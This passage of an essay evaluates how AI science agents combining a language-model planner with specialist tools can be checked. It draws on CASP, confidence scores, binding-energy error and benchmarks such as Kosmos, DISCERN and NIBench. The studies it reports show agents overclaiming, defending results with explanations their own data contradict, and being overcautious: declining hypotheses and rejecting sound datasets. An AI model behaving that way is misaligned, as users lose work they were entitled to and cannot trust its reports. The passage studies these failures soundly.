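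Crystallographers can also check a predicted structure by using it to interpret their X-ray data. This method, called molecular replacement, usually works only if the prediction is within about 1.5 ångströms of the true structure. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) describes a test on 215 crystal structures for which the original researchers had probably tried this method and failed. With AlphaFold's predictions, the method worked for 208 of them.

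### Blind tests

Comparing predictions with published structures is an imperfect check. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that knowing the structure can bias a prediction toward it, even when researchers are careful. The structure may also have been in a neural network's training data.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, avoids this problem. Every two years since 1994, experimental laboratories have given its organizers the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. In the 2024 round, CASP16, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 models.

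For single proteins, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that the field as a whole didn't get any folds wrong. Complexes of several molecules were much harder, and according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. The mutation disrupted binding to a partner, so a planner that had framed the variant question correctly would have needed to predict a complex, and that prediction would have been less dependable than the one actually used.

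The latest round, CASP17, ended with a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in Chinese for Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and estimates of model accuracy. The team's system runs several prediction engines side by side and selects among their candidates.

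CASP no longer measures how the tools do on ordinary proteins. In its call for targets, CASP (2026) told laboratories that a structure probably isn't hard enough to include if AlphaFold3 can model it well. The organizers wanted antibodies bound to their targets, which they call a major failure area, as well as RNA, proteins with few known relatives, and drug-like molecules bound to proteins. So a CASP17 score probably understates how often a typical user gets a good structure, but it better reflects how the tools do on unfamiliar cases.

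### What the confidence scores mean

Most users have no experimental structure to compare a prediction with, so they rely on the model's own estimate of its accuracy. AlphaFold's best-known such estimate is pLDDT, the predicted local distance difference test score.

*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (2026) explains how the test, LDDT, compares distances between atoms. LDDT takes pairs of atoms that are close together in the real structure and finds the fraction whose distance the prediction reproduces to within 0.5 ångströms. It repeats this for 1, 2 and 4 ångströms and averages the four fractions. Suppose an amino acid has 40 such distances, and the prediction gets 20 right to within 0.5 ångströms, 30 to within 1, 36 to within 2 and all 40 to within 4. The fractions are 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00, so the score is 0.79, or 79 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

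Calculating LDDT requires the real structure. Part of AlphaFold's network was trained on known structures to estimate this score, and pLDDT is its estimate for a new prediction. A pLDDT of 79 therefore means a predicted LDDT of about 79, not a 79 percent chance of being right. By convention, scores of 90 or more count as very high, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low, and anything less as very low. *Fold or flop* (2026) stresses that the score reflects only local accuracy. Two halves of a protein can both score above 90 even when the angle between them is wrong.

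Predicted aligned error estimates, for each pair of amino acids, how far off the predicted position of the first would be, in ångströms, if someone lined up the prediction and the real structure on the second. In a protein with two halves, low values within each half and high values between them mean that the model assigns high confidence to the shape of each half but low confidence to how they fit together. For a complex of two proteins, the relevant values are those between the proteins.

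The AlphaFold team's *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) found that pLDDT was well calibrated on 10,215 protein chains kept out of training. Terwilliger and colleagues measured what the scores meant in distance:

| pLDDT | Typical error in position | Share more than 2 ångströms off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
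| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Matching atoms in two experiments typically differed in position by 0.3 ångströms. The score tracks the error, but one in ten positions in the top band was still off by more than 2 ångströms. An agent studying a drug-binding pocket needs many positions to be right at once. If errors were independent, a pocket of ten amino acids, all scoring above 90, would have every position within 2 ångströms only 35 percent of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the real figure is higher, but the table doesn't include it.

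These figures are for AlphaFold2, and newer models' confidence scores are more accurate. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) compared predicted with actual LDDT for 54 groups, and the best results came from groups that had used AlphaFold3. AlphaFold3's scores were less accurate on contacts between different proteins, which is unsurprising for an estimate of local accuracy. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) partly remedies this by converting AlphaFold's scores for the contact surface into well-calibrated probabilities that the predicted surface meets a set quality standard.

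Confidence scores are much less useful for choosing between similar candidates. Each CASP16 group could submit up to five models per protein and had to put its favorite first. Yuan and colleagues found that for many of the top groups, the favorite was the best of the five only slightly more often than the 20 percent expected by chance. The most successful group picked its best model in 30 of 74 cases. A planner that generates many structures and keeps the one with the highest score may therefore discard a better one.

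Some agents predict structures themselves instead of using a specialist tool. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested general coding agents on this task. They did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but they too were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. AlphaFold's error table does not apply to structures that a planner produces this way, so the distinction between tool and planner matters for checking as well as for dividing the work.

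### Checking a computed energy

An agent needs computed energies to estimate how tightly a drug binds, how stable a protein is, or how fast a reaction goes. Four standard checks apply to these energies.

A convergence test checks whether the calculation ran correctly. A quantum-mechanical program describes electrons with a limited set of mathematical functions, so the user enlarges the set until the energy stops changing. A simulation of moving atoms needs to run long enough, and more than once. Wagen includes the number of repeat runs among the choices an agent makes when setting up such a simulation. If three repeats differ by 2 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), no single run should be trusted to within 1 kcal/mol.

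Some errors in a tool's output can be found without an experiment because the results contradict each other. Suppose a program estimates that changing drug A into drug B weakens binding by 0.8 kcal/mol, changing B into C strengthens it by 1.5, and changing C back into A weakens it by 1.2. The three changes should sum to zero because they end at the drug they started from, but they sum to 0.5, so at least one of the estimates is wrong.

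A calculation can converge on a wrong answer, though, if the method leaves out something important. Chemists therefore compare the result with one from a more exact method. Density functional theory, which is widely used in computational chemistry, approximates how electrons affect each other. Coupled-cluster methods treat this more fully, but for the usual reference version, doubling the size of the molecule multiplies the computing time by about 128. Chemists can run them on small molecules or fragments, but then have to assume that the accuracy carries over to the whole system. Machine-learned models of atomic forces typically learn from density functional calculations, so agreement with those calculations shows that the model reproduces them well, but the calculations themselves may still be wrong.

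The last comparison is with experiment. The usual standard is an error of no more than 1 kcal/mol, which chemists call chemical accuracy. This sounds strict, but binding depends on energy exponentially:

ΔG = RT ln K_d

Here ΔG is the binding energy (strictly, the free energy of binding), R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. K_d, the dissociation constant, is the concentration of free drug at which half the protein molecules have a drug molecule attached. At room temperature RT is about 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1.4 kcal/mol in ΔG changes K_d by a factor of e^(1.4/0.593), or about 10.6.

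Take a drug with a true K_d of 100 nanomolar (nM), which is typical of a promising early compound:

| | Binding energy (kcal/mol) | K_d | Protein occupied at 100 nM of free drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −9.55 | 100 nM | 50% |
| Computed, 1.4 too strong | −10.95 | 9.4 nM | 91% |
| Computed, 1.4 too weak | −8.15 | 1,060 nM | 9% |

A 15 percent error in the energy is enough to confuse a drug that occupies nearly all of its target with one that occupies very little of it. Even an error of 1 kcal/mol, which meets the standard, changes K_d by a factor of about 5.4. The error can be larger when comparing two drugs. If each computed energy has a typical error of 1 kcal/mol and the errors are independent, the difference between the energies has a typical error of 1.4 kcal/mol, which changes the ratio of the K_d values by a factor of about ten. For closely related drugs, the errors often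 partly cancel, so programs tend to be better at ranking similar compounds than at predicting absolute values.

The same arithmetic applies to the variant case. The stability predictor returned 0.3 kcal/mol, and the example assumed that a laboratory measurement confirmed it. Without that measurement, suppose the predictor's errors followed a bell curve, with a typical error of 1 kcal/mol. There would be roughly a one-in-four chance that the true value was above 1 kcal/mol, Liao and Lehner's cutoff for a destabilizing variant. The planner would then have had only a weak reason to rule out even the one mechanism it tested.

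Nobody can show that a program is more accurate than the data used to test it, and experimental data have errors too. Measurements of the same K_d in different laboratories often differ by a factor of two or three, which corresponds to 0.4 to 0.7 kcal/mol.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

Comparing a tool's output with experiment cannot show whether the planner asked for the right quantity. One of the hardest proteins in CASP16 is an example. The laboratory used a shortened piece of a bird virus protein, containing one complete domain (a part that folds as a unit) and a fragment of the next. In the experiment, the fragment folded back onto the complete domain, but most groups predicted that it would stick out as a long helix. Yuan and colleagues think that cutting the protein changed the fragment's shape, and that current methods are insensitive to such cuts.

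The helix was wrong as a prediction of the shortened piece. But a planner trying to determine the protein's structure in the virus should have requested a prediction for the full-length version. Even a perfect prediction of the shortened piece could have been misleading for that purpose, and it would still have passed a check against the laboratory's structure.

The wrong number of protein copies in a complex causes a similar problem. A protein from the bacterium that causes Lyme disease works in groups of six. In the phase of CASP16 where predictors had to work out the number themselves, one laboratory chose twelve and also got the shape of the individual protein wrong. It got that shape right once the organizers supplied the correct number. A hybrid agent's planner makes choices like this whenever it fills in a tool's inputs. It also picks the settings, and a program that maps histone marks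 (chemical tags on the proteins that package DNA) can run well with the wrong setting.

### Ranking the checks

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers, based on whether passing the check guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. The table lists their tiers, with examples of where common tools and steps would fall.

| Tier | Check | Example in a hybrid agent |
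|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | A proof that the program Lean accepts |
| II | Tests that run automatically | Analysis code, or an equation tested on data not used to fit it |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | A predicted structure compared with a density map; a computed K_d compared with a measured one |
| IV | Tracing a claim to its source | A literature search tool's answer |
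| V | Learned or indirect score | A docking score that stands in for binding strength |
| VI | Human expert judgment | A chemist's look at how a molecule sits in a pocket |
| VII | Agreement between agents, or logs | Two agents that reach the same conclusion |
| VIII | The model's own opinion | A planner's grade for its own report |

Confidence scores are harder to place. The survey's text discusses pLDDT and predicted aligned error with the bottom three tiers, but a table in its appendix lists scientific prediction models under Tier III. The text's placement is better justified, because pLDDT is a model's estimate of its own reliability rather than an independent measurement. Still, grouping it with a planner's assessment of its own report seems too harsh, since researchers have tested pLDDT on millions of amino acids and know roughly how often each score is wrong. Ding, Nannapaneni and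 colleagues themselves call such scores the strongest source of checkable intermediate evidence that agents have.

The tiers apply to individual claims, so one run can include several tiers. The next observation physically checks a telescope agent's decision about where to point, but the agent's explanation of the spectrum may go unchecked. The survey warns that the best-checked claim in a report can make the others seem more credible than they should. This can happen even in Tier I. Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, which is a problem of framing.

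### The objection that the line is too sharp

A skeptic can use this against the concentration argument. If a tool's confidence score is itself a prediction, then trusting the tool means trusting a neural network's estimate of its own accuracy, and the contrast with an opaque planner looks exaggerated. A similar objection applies to an energy calculation that nobody has compared with an experiment.

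The checks are also weakest where people most want the tool. A biologist who already has an experimental structure rarely needs a prediction. Predictions are valuable mainly for new proteins, new drugs and new combinations, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues write that when a model extrapolates, "nothing in the confidence number flags" it. CASP reports that deep learning often falls short of experimental accuracy for drug-like molecules bound to proteins, especially where there is little similar data, and that methods for RNA fail badly without a related known structure. The tools are improving, though. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a system more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold3 on a benchmark of unfamiliar protein-drug pairs, which also implies that AlphaFold3 had been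 getting many of them wrong.

This objection seriously weakens the strongest form of the argument. In the earlier model, with tools correct in 99 percent of runs, 97 percent of unsound conclusions came from runs in which every tool output was correct. If the tools are correct in only half of runs, which may be closer to the truth for difficult complexes, that share falls to 26 percent with the same invented figures for judgment. Bad tool outputs would then play a part in most failures, and improving or checking the tools would be the obvious priority. The share reaches one half when the tools are correct in about 74 percent of runs. Whether the remaining error is mostly in the planner's judgment therefore depends on the scientific problem, and it may be for an agent that works on single, well-studied proteins but not for one that designs antibodies.

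The distinction between tool outputs and planner judgment holds as long as tool outputs are easier to check, even if they can't be checked completely. Researchers can say how often a prediction with a pLDDT confidence score above 90 is wrong, and they can name the types of molecule on which the tools fail. When a single prediction matters enough, they usually know which measurement would settle it, even if that takes months. Nobody has comparable error data for a planner's choice of question, and often no single measurement would show that the choice was wrong.

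This reply seems right, but it gives the planner another decision to make, which is when to trust a tool's output. Someone has to notice when a protein is unlike those used to test the confidence score, or when an energy difference is smaller than the method's error. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues say that the field has no standard protocol for when to accept a predicted value and when to require a resource-intensive check. Unless developers or users have set a rule, a hybrid agent leaves that choice to the planner, so the planner's judgment matters more when the checks on tools are weak.

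## Do correct tool outputs lead to sound conclusions?

The model of where errors fall used an invented number, 0.8, for the chance that the planner interprets correct outputs correctly. Since late 2025, several groups have published results that help replace it. They checked an agent's calculations separately from the claims it based on them, so their results show how often correct calculations led to unsound claims.

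### Expert checks on Kosmos's statements

The AI scientist Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) took a dataset and a broad research objective and worked for up to 12 hours. It ran data-analysis and literature-search agents in parallel, pooled their findings and wrote three or four reports. An average run executed 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Every statement in a report cited its source, so readers could trace it, but it could still be false.

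To find out how many statements were true, the developers sent 102 of them from three reports to expert scientists. These evaluators couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. For a statement based on data analysis, they analyzed the same dataset themselves and asked whether the central idea held up. For a statement from the literature, they looked for support in published papers. For a synthesis statement, which interpreted the findings, they were told to accept a summary of the results as correct and judge only whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it.

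| Type of statement | Upheld | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The developers published percentages, and the counts above are the only whole numbers that produce them and add up to 102. The intervals for analysis and synthesis overlap slightly, between 74 and 77 percent, but if both types were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap this extreme only about 2 percent of the time. The size of the gap is much less certain, and anything from 5 to 50 percentage points fits the data. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the statements as independent when they came from only three reports.

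The synthesis figure is the most useful one here because the evaluators assumed the underlying results were correct. In one case, Kosmos compared fats in the brains of mice. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of one class of membrane fat in cooled mice, 30.0 percent in mice that had the same treatment but stayed warm, and 30.6 percent in untreated mice. Kosmos concluded that the shift suggested an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The evaluator rejected this because the difference was small, the untreated mice fell in the middle, and nothing showed that a change of this size would affect how a membrane works.

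Kosmos also made analytical errors. In another rejected statement, it appeared to have mixed up the values for some of the mice, which turned a weak correlation into a strong one. If a synthesis statement rests on a single analysis, and errors in analysis and inference are independent, both would be right only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50).

The audit has weaknesses beyond its size. When an evaluator was unsure because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it and asked again, so the percentages are for slightly clearer statements than Kosmos wrote. The sample also had no statements by human scientists for comparison, and they overinterpret results too. Mitchener and colleagues suspect the low synthesis score comes from Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. They add that the audit didn't assess whether Kosmos chose the analyses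 most likely to yield something interesting.

The system has also changed. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026), in *How We Built Kosmos*, call the 2025 version "Legacy Kosmos". Its replacement is an agent that writes its own code and discusses the approach with the user as it works. They give no new accuracy figures for individual statements, so their account doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

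One outside audit of the older system exists. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, took three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed about radiation biology, rebuilt the analyses and asked how often randomly chosen genes would have done as well:

- Kosmos proposed that the activity of certain DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly p53, a protein that responds to such damage, reacts to radiation. The data covered four cell lines and showed a weak negative correlation. About 76 percent of random gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong, so Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis false.
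- Kosmos named two genes whose activity should predict how breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than chance. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 0.39 percent of random genes matched.
- Kosmos proposed a set of 12 genes to predict whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. It ranked patients better than about 98 percent of random sets did, but its estimated effect on risk was unremarkable. They called this one uncertain.

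Even the successful result needs some caution because, as Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge, they tested each hypothesis on the same data Kosmos had used. If 0.39 percent of 10,000 genes do as well as CDO1, that is 39 genes, and a system that searches a large dataset for strong correlations will find some whether or not they mean anything. A new set of cell lines would be a much better test.

### Right-looking results with the wrong physics

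Judging a synthesis statement takes an expert's opinion, but Eulig (2026), in *Position*, set a task where the agent's own data could disprove its explanation. Coding agents used a standard particle-physics simulator to study a light sensor in glacial ice. Fast muons and electrons give off faint flashes as they cross the ice, and the agents had to find out whether the photons' arrival times at a single sensor can distinguish the two particles.

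They can, if the agent measures the right thing. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its path shines directly at the sensor. That light arrives in a sharp burst, with stragglers behind it. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, and their light arrives over about ten nanoseconds. One good measure is therefore the share of photons that arrive within a short time W of the first:

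f_early(W) = photons arriving within W of the first / all photons in the event

This share was about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons when W was one nanosecond and the particle passed 10 meters from the sensor. At 25 meters, only about four photons arrive per event, and a single run of 50 events is too small to measure the difference reliably.

Eulig wrote four sets of instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 worked through each set five times, and two Gemini 2.5 models each worked through every set once, for 28 runs. The table shows in how many runs the agent reached a result that held up on its own data but defended it with physics the data contradicted or a general claim the data didn't support.

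| Instructions | Claude runs | Gemini runs |
|---|---|---|
| The research question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| The question, fixed distances and a five-step procedure that includes self-criticism | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The formula for f_early and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two candidate measures and background information, part of it false | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 20 | 3 of 8 |

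The three Claude runs that received only the question all made the same mistake. Each realized that early light matters, but defined "early" as the first 20 to 25 percent of the event's own duration. By this measure, electrons had more early light than muons at 10 meters (0.92 against 0.69), and the agents attributed this to the compact shower producing a sharper burst.

The measure mostly reflected how many photons arrived. An electron event at this distance has about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it is more likely to include a very late one. In a made-up example, an electron event has 100 photons, 99 of them within 10 nanoseconds and one at 80. The first quarter of the event lasts 20 nanoseconds and contains 99 percent of the light. If a muon event has 14 photons and the last arrives at 24 nanoseconds, its first quarter lasts only 6 nanoseconds and may miss several photons.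 The electron scores higher because of its one late photon, whatever the shape of its burst. The agents could have found that the muon has the sharper burst by counting photons in the first nanosecond, using data they already had.

One Claude agent that received the partly false background information tested the claim it was given but not its own claims. The background said that electrons should have the larger share of early photons, and all five Claude agents checked this against their data and rejected it. This agent then chose a different measure, the overall spread in arrival times, and wrote that geometry gives muons a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table had 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 meters and 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed f_early, saying the direction of the difference was unreliable, although its table showed a higher f_early for muons at all three distances.

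When Eulig supplied the formula, all five Claude agents computed it correctly, picked a suitable window and warned that the result was unreliable at 25 meters. None of the five given only the question found a timing measure that worked across the range. Both groups used the same simulator and model, so the difference must come from deciding what to measure. That decision is most of a planner's job, and supplying the formula removes most of it.

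These counts show that the failure exists, as Eulig says, but not how common it is. The rate of 4 in 20 depends on the mix of instructions, and in five of those runs the agent already had the answer. The evidence comes from one simulated detector, and Eulig alone classified the runs, after they had finished. Some classifications are also strict. The three Claude agents that misread early light each led their report with another measure and stated the distances at which their results held. A lenient reader might call the false explanation a side error, although a physicist would need a correct one to use the result at another distance or energy.

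### Testing a claim under other conditions

Eulig proposes a low-effort test for this kind of error. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict which of two quantities should be larger under conditions that the agent didn't use to justify that explanation, then looks up or simulates the result. If the prediction fails, a person should examine the claim before anyone relies on it.

One of the Gemini runs shows how this works. The agent argued that electron showers spread light out, so arrival times should vary more for electrons than for muons at every distance. Its own data gave these spreads:

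| Distance | Electrons | Muons | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5.68 ns | 4.73 ns | Holds |
| 20 m | 9.10 ns | 10.25 ns | Fails |
| 25 m | 6.61 ns | 8.84 ns | Fails |

The test caught four of the seven faulty runs. In all four, the contradicting numbers were already in the agent's results, so the test needed no new simulation.

It missed the three runs that misinterpreted early light. Those agents had seen their measure weaken with distance and limited their claims accordingly, so they broke no general rule. Eulig caught them by recalculating f_early on the agents' data and finding that it was higher for muons, which contradicted the agents' explanation. This works only if the reviewer already knows a sound measure, which is realistic for a benchmark or a replication but much less so for an open question.

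Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their combined score of seven out of seven doesn't predict how well they would do on new runs. Passing the test also proves little, since a wrong explanation can make correct predictions at every setting tested. The test still has a large advantage over asking a second language model, which may be convinced by a coherent but false argument, because the simulator's output doesn't depend on how convincing the argument is.

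### Why perfect scores fall so steeply in DISCERN

Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, tested more models on more kinds of work. Their benchmark has 203 tasks based on public data from eight areas of the life sciences, and eight models attempted them. The tasks come in three levels:

- Level 1 (79 tasks) gives the agent a dataset that may contain a planted defect and asks whether the data are fit to use.
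- Level 2 (102 tasks) asks for an analysis that may contain a trap, such as a hidden confounding factor or an unsuitable tool setting.
- Level 3 (22 tasks) supplies finished results and asks for a hypothesis. The agent has to defend it through three rounds of criticism from other language models.

| Level | Perfect scores | Mean score, top model | Mean score, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: data | 60.8% | 86.1 | 74 |
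| 2: analysis | 34.2% | 76.8 | 68 |
| 3: hypothesis | 0.6% | 72.8 | 65 |

Mean scores fall far less than the figures for perfect scores. The top model, GPT-6 Astra, loses about 13 points on its mean score between the first level and the third. Perfect scores alone would suggest that agents prepare data well but almost never produce a good hypothesis.

Much of the contrast comes from the scoring. A Level 2 score averages four parts: whether the analysis is correct, whether the agent noticed the problem, whether it chose a suitable method and whether its conclusion reflects the limits of the result. Level 3 averages fidelity to the evidence, reasoning and novelty, and reasoning covers five things. Having more parts makes a perfect score harder to get. Suppose an agent gets full marks on each part 80 percent of the time and half marks otherwise. Its mean is 90 however many parts there are. If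 the parts are independent, its chance of a perfect score is 80 percent with one part, 41 percent with four and 21 percent with seven.

At Level 3, an agent that declines to propose a hypothesis earns partial credit if it gives a good reason. Agents declined in 78 of 172 eligible evaluations, so nearly half of the evaluations could not realistically earn a perfect score. GPT-6 Astra submitted one hypothesis in 20 eligible tasks. Its mean score of 72.8 therefore mostly reflects how Huang and colleagues chose to score well-argued refusals, and is very weak evidence of the quality of its hypotheses.

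A comparison within Level 2 avoids these problems, because it uses two parts of the same evaluation. In 425 evaluations with a trap, the agent got full marks for noticing the problem, but in 126 of these (30 percent) it got only half marks for the conclusion, because the result it stated didn't properly reflect the problem. The share ranged from 19 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 38 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent that missed the problem might just need better technical knowledge, but these agents had the knowledge and didn't fully use it.

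### A histone map with the wrong default

One Level 2 task shows how a trap works. Chemical tags on histones, the proteins that package DNA, help control which genes are active. One of these tags, H3K27me3, is usually found at genes that are switched off. To map it, researchers use an antibody to pull out pieces of DNA attached to histones with this tag, sequence them, and run a program called a peak caller to find where in the genome the pieces pile up.

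The default setting in this task suits the many proteins that touch DNA at a single short site and produce narrow peaks, but the H3K27me3 tag covers long stretches of DNA. With the default, the program runs without an error and returns a list of regions that looks complete, but it breaks each long stretch into fragments and underestimates how much of the genome carries the tag.

Suppose the tag covers a continuous stretch of 50,000 DNA letters, and the program reports 20 separate peaks of 500 letters each. Every peak may be real, and someone who checked each one against the sequencing data would find no error. But together the peaks cover only 10,000 letters, a fifth of the tagged stretch. A planner could then report that the region has many small control sites, or that most of it isn't silenced.

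It is hard to say whether the tool's output was correct in this case. The program ran as configured, but the planner (or whoever left the default in place) chose settings outside the tool's validity domain for this tag. This is a tool-selection error that looks like a clean result. Such errors also occur in astrophysics, where Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, found valid code that silently produced plausible but inaccurate results.

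Agents can also find defects that aren't there. Huang and colleagues included datasets with no defect, and the eight models correctly accepted them in 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra accepted one in eight and Claude Opus 5 five in eight. The sample is small and the cases were deliberately chosen, and agents in a benchmark full of planted defects may learn to expect them. But if agents behave this way in real projects, they will throw away good data, and their reports may look careful.

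### When every number reproduces

*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the cleanest measurement so far, tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 36 claims from three published studies of Alzheimer's disease. The models received raw tables from a patient database covering 5,029 participants. For each claim, the model had to choose the participants, measurements and methods, run the analysis, and say whether the data supported the claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Each model went through each study three times, which gave 108 judgments per model and 18 runs in total.

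In all 18 runs, the agents' code reproduced every number they reported, and Zhong and colleagues' tests for common data-processing mistakes found none. But each model agreed with the experts' conclusion in only 79 of 108 judgments (73 percent).

Neither model ever called a supported claim contradicted, or the reverse. They disagreed with the experts about whether the evidence was strong enough for a definite answer, and they tended to err in opposite directions:

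| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Too certain | 18 | 7 |
| Too cautious | 11 | 22 |
| Total disagreements | 29 | 29 |

GPT-6 Astra went wrong on the claim that people with two warning signs of Alzheimer's in their brain scans are more likely to develop dementia. Six of 36 such people did, compared with two of more than 340 who had neither sign. The experts' analysis supported the claim under all 16 methods they tried. The model rated it undetermined in all three runs because there were so few cases, even though its own 95 percent interval for the increase in risk excluded zero.

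The other claim concerned a change in patients over time. The experts tested it by repeatedly drawing random samples of participants and rerunning the analysis. They called the claim undetermined because the association appeared in only 68 percent of these samples. Claude Opus 5.5 called it supported in all three runs. In one run, it did a similar resampling test and got an interval that included zero, so the test did not rule out there being no effect. It dismissed this result because 94 percent of its alternative analyses gave a significant result. But those analyses all used the same participants. If that sample was unusual by chance, they would all be misleading in the same way, so the agent gave their agreement far too much weight.

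Access to data helped overall. When the models had to answer from memory, Claude scored 59 percent and GPT-6 Astra 41 percent. But on the study of how the protein tau builds up in the brain, Claude's score fell from 75 percent without data to 67 percent with it, so a correct analysis can apparently lead a planner to abandon a correct belief.

The 73 percent figure comes from only 36 separate claims, all about one disease, and repeated runs on the same claim aren't independent. The experts' line between "supported" and "undetermined" is also partly a convention. Someone with a looser standard might agree with Claude on the second claim, but ignoring the resampling test for the reason Claude gave seems harder to defend.

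### How wide the gap is

These studies are good evidence that correct outputs often lead to unsound conclusions. Experts rejected 42 percent of Kosmos's synthesis statements and 27 percent of the judgments in NIBench, while 30 percent of the DISCERN agents' conclusions fell short after the agents had noticed the problem. These percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be averaged, but all three are far above 1 percent, a rate that would leave little judgment error to concentrate.

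They also suggest that the made-up numbers in the earlier model weren't far off. Zhong and colleagues supplied the claims, so their agents had to get only tool selection and interpretation right. The model's values for those steps, 0.9 and 0.8, multiply to 0.72, and the agents scored 0.73. The close match is luck, and other fields could give quite different values, but the model's pessimism about judgment now has some evidence behind it.

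Most of the errors are claims that go further than the evidence. In *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited five machine-learning papers that AI agents had written from experimental results. The numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors were sentences that went beyond the study, such as a conclusion about linear classifiers, a broad family of methods, when the agents had tested only one of them. The system's own claim checker had passed these sentences because each one matched a finding that the data did support. Five papers is a small sample, and Nguyen and Bagci built one of the two systems they audited. But an outsider can easily repeat this kind of audit, and the Kosmos reports show the same pattern.

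Planners don't always overclaim, though. GPT-6 Astra was too cautious in NIBench, and in DISCERN it rejected most of the sound datasets and declined to propose hypotheses in nearly every eligible task. Two research groups using different tasks found the same excessive caution in one model, which makes the worry about shared planners more concrete. A checker that looks only for overclaiming would miss this caution. But the caution isn't fixed, since the same model accepted evidence that conflicted with its expectations in DISCERN's tasks on nuclear decay.

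Agents also can't be relied on to produce correct outputs in large projects. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to redo the analyses of 20 published biology studies from raw data, following the original methods. The best model reproduced 48 percent of the requested results closely enough to preserve their main meaning. On datasets over 100 gigabytes, the average score across models was 0.10. Some mismatches may come from errors in the original papers. Even so, bad outputs probably cause more failures than bad interpretation in work of this size, so checking the calculations should come first.

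These studies offer little evidence about problem framing, the part of planner judgment that caused the trouble in the variant case, because Zhong and colleagues supplied the claims, Huang and colleagues the tasks, and Koch and colleagues the questions and the methods. The closest evidence is a side result in Eulig's study. Of the five Claude agents that followed the five-step procedure, four gave up on timing measures at the step where they had to challenge their own conclusions. Three switched to counting photons and one to a statistical combination of measures. The research question was whether arrival times could distinguish the particles, but these agents ended up answering whether anything in the data could. Eulig's table lists no contradicted physics for any of the four.

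## Does the judgment sit in the model or in the program around it?

A scaffold is ordinary code that anyone with access can read, but nobody can read a language model's judgment from its weights in the same way. If good framing, tool selection and interpretation came from the scaffold, people could write them down, inspect and correct them. If they come from the model, developers have to train them in, and outsiders mostly have to judge them by results.

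Ríos-García and colleagues tested this and concluded firmly that the judgment sits in the model. They estimated that the choice of scaffold, the program around the model, accounts for only 1.5 percent of the explained variance in agents' success, and said that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the agents' reasoning. Their data clearly show that the model matters, but they are weak evidence about what a better scaffold could do.

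### Three models in two scaffolds

The study covered more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In four of them, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure: simulate a material, build a computer model of a catalyst's surface, train a program to predict the properties of materials, or operate a real atomic force microscope. In three others, it had to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the metal ions in a solution, or the wiring of a resistor network. The eighth, planning how to make a molecule from chemicals that can be bought, fell in between.

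The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and each ran in two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text, marked with tags. In structured tool calling, the model calls tools through its built-in interface. Both scaffolds used the same tools and tasks, and neither added a separate planner, a critic or a memory of earlier tasks.

Agents did well on closely guided procedures and badly when they had to identify hidden structures. Claude, the strongest model, built the catalyst surface correctly every time. When it had the widest choice of ions, it identified those in the solution in 28 percent of runs with ReAct and 22 percent with tool calling.

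### How the variance was divided

Ríos-García and colleagues first measured each model's ability separately from its performance as an agent. All three models answered multiple-choice questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and others reasoning. A standard formula from educational testing turned the answers into ability scores:

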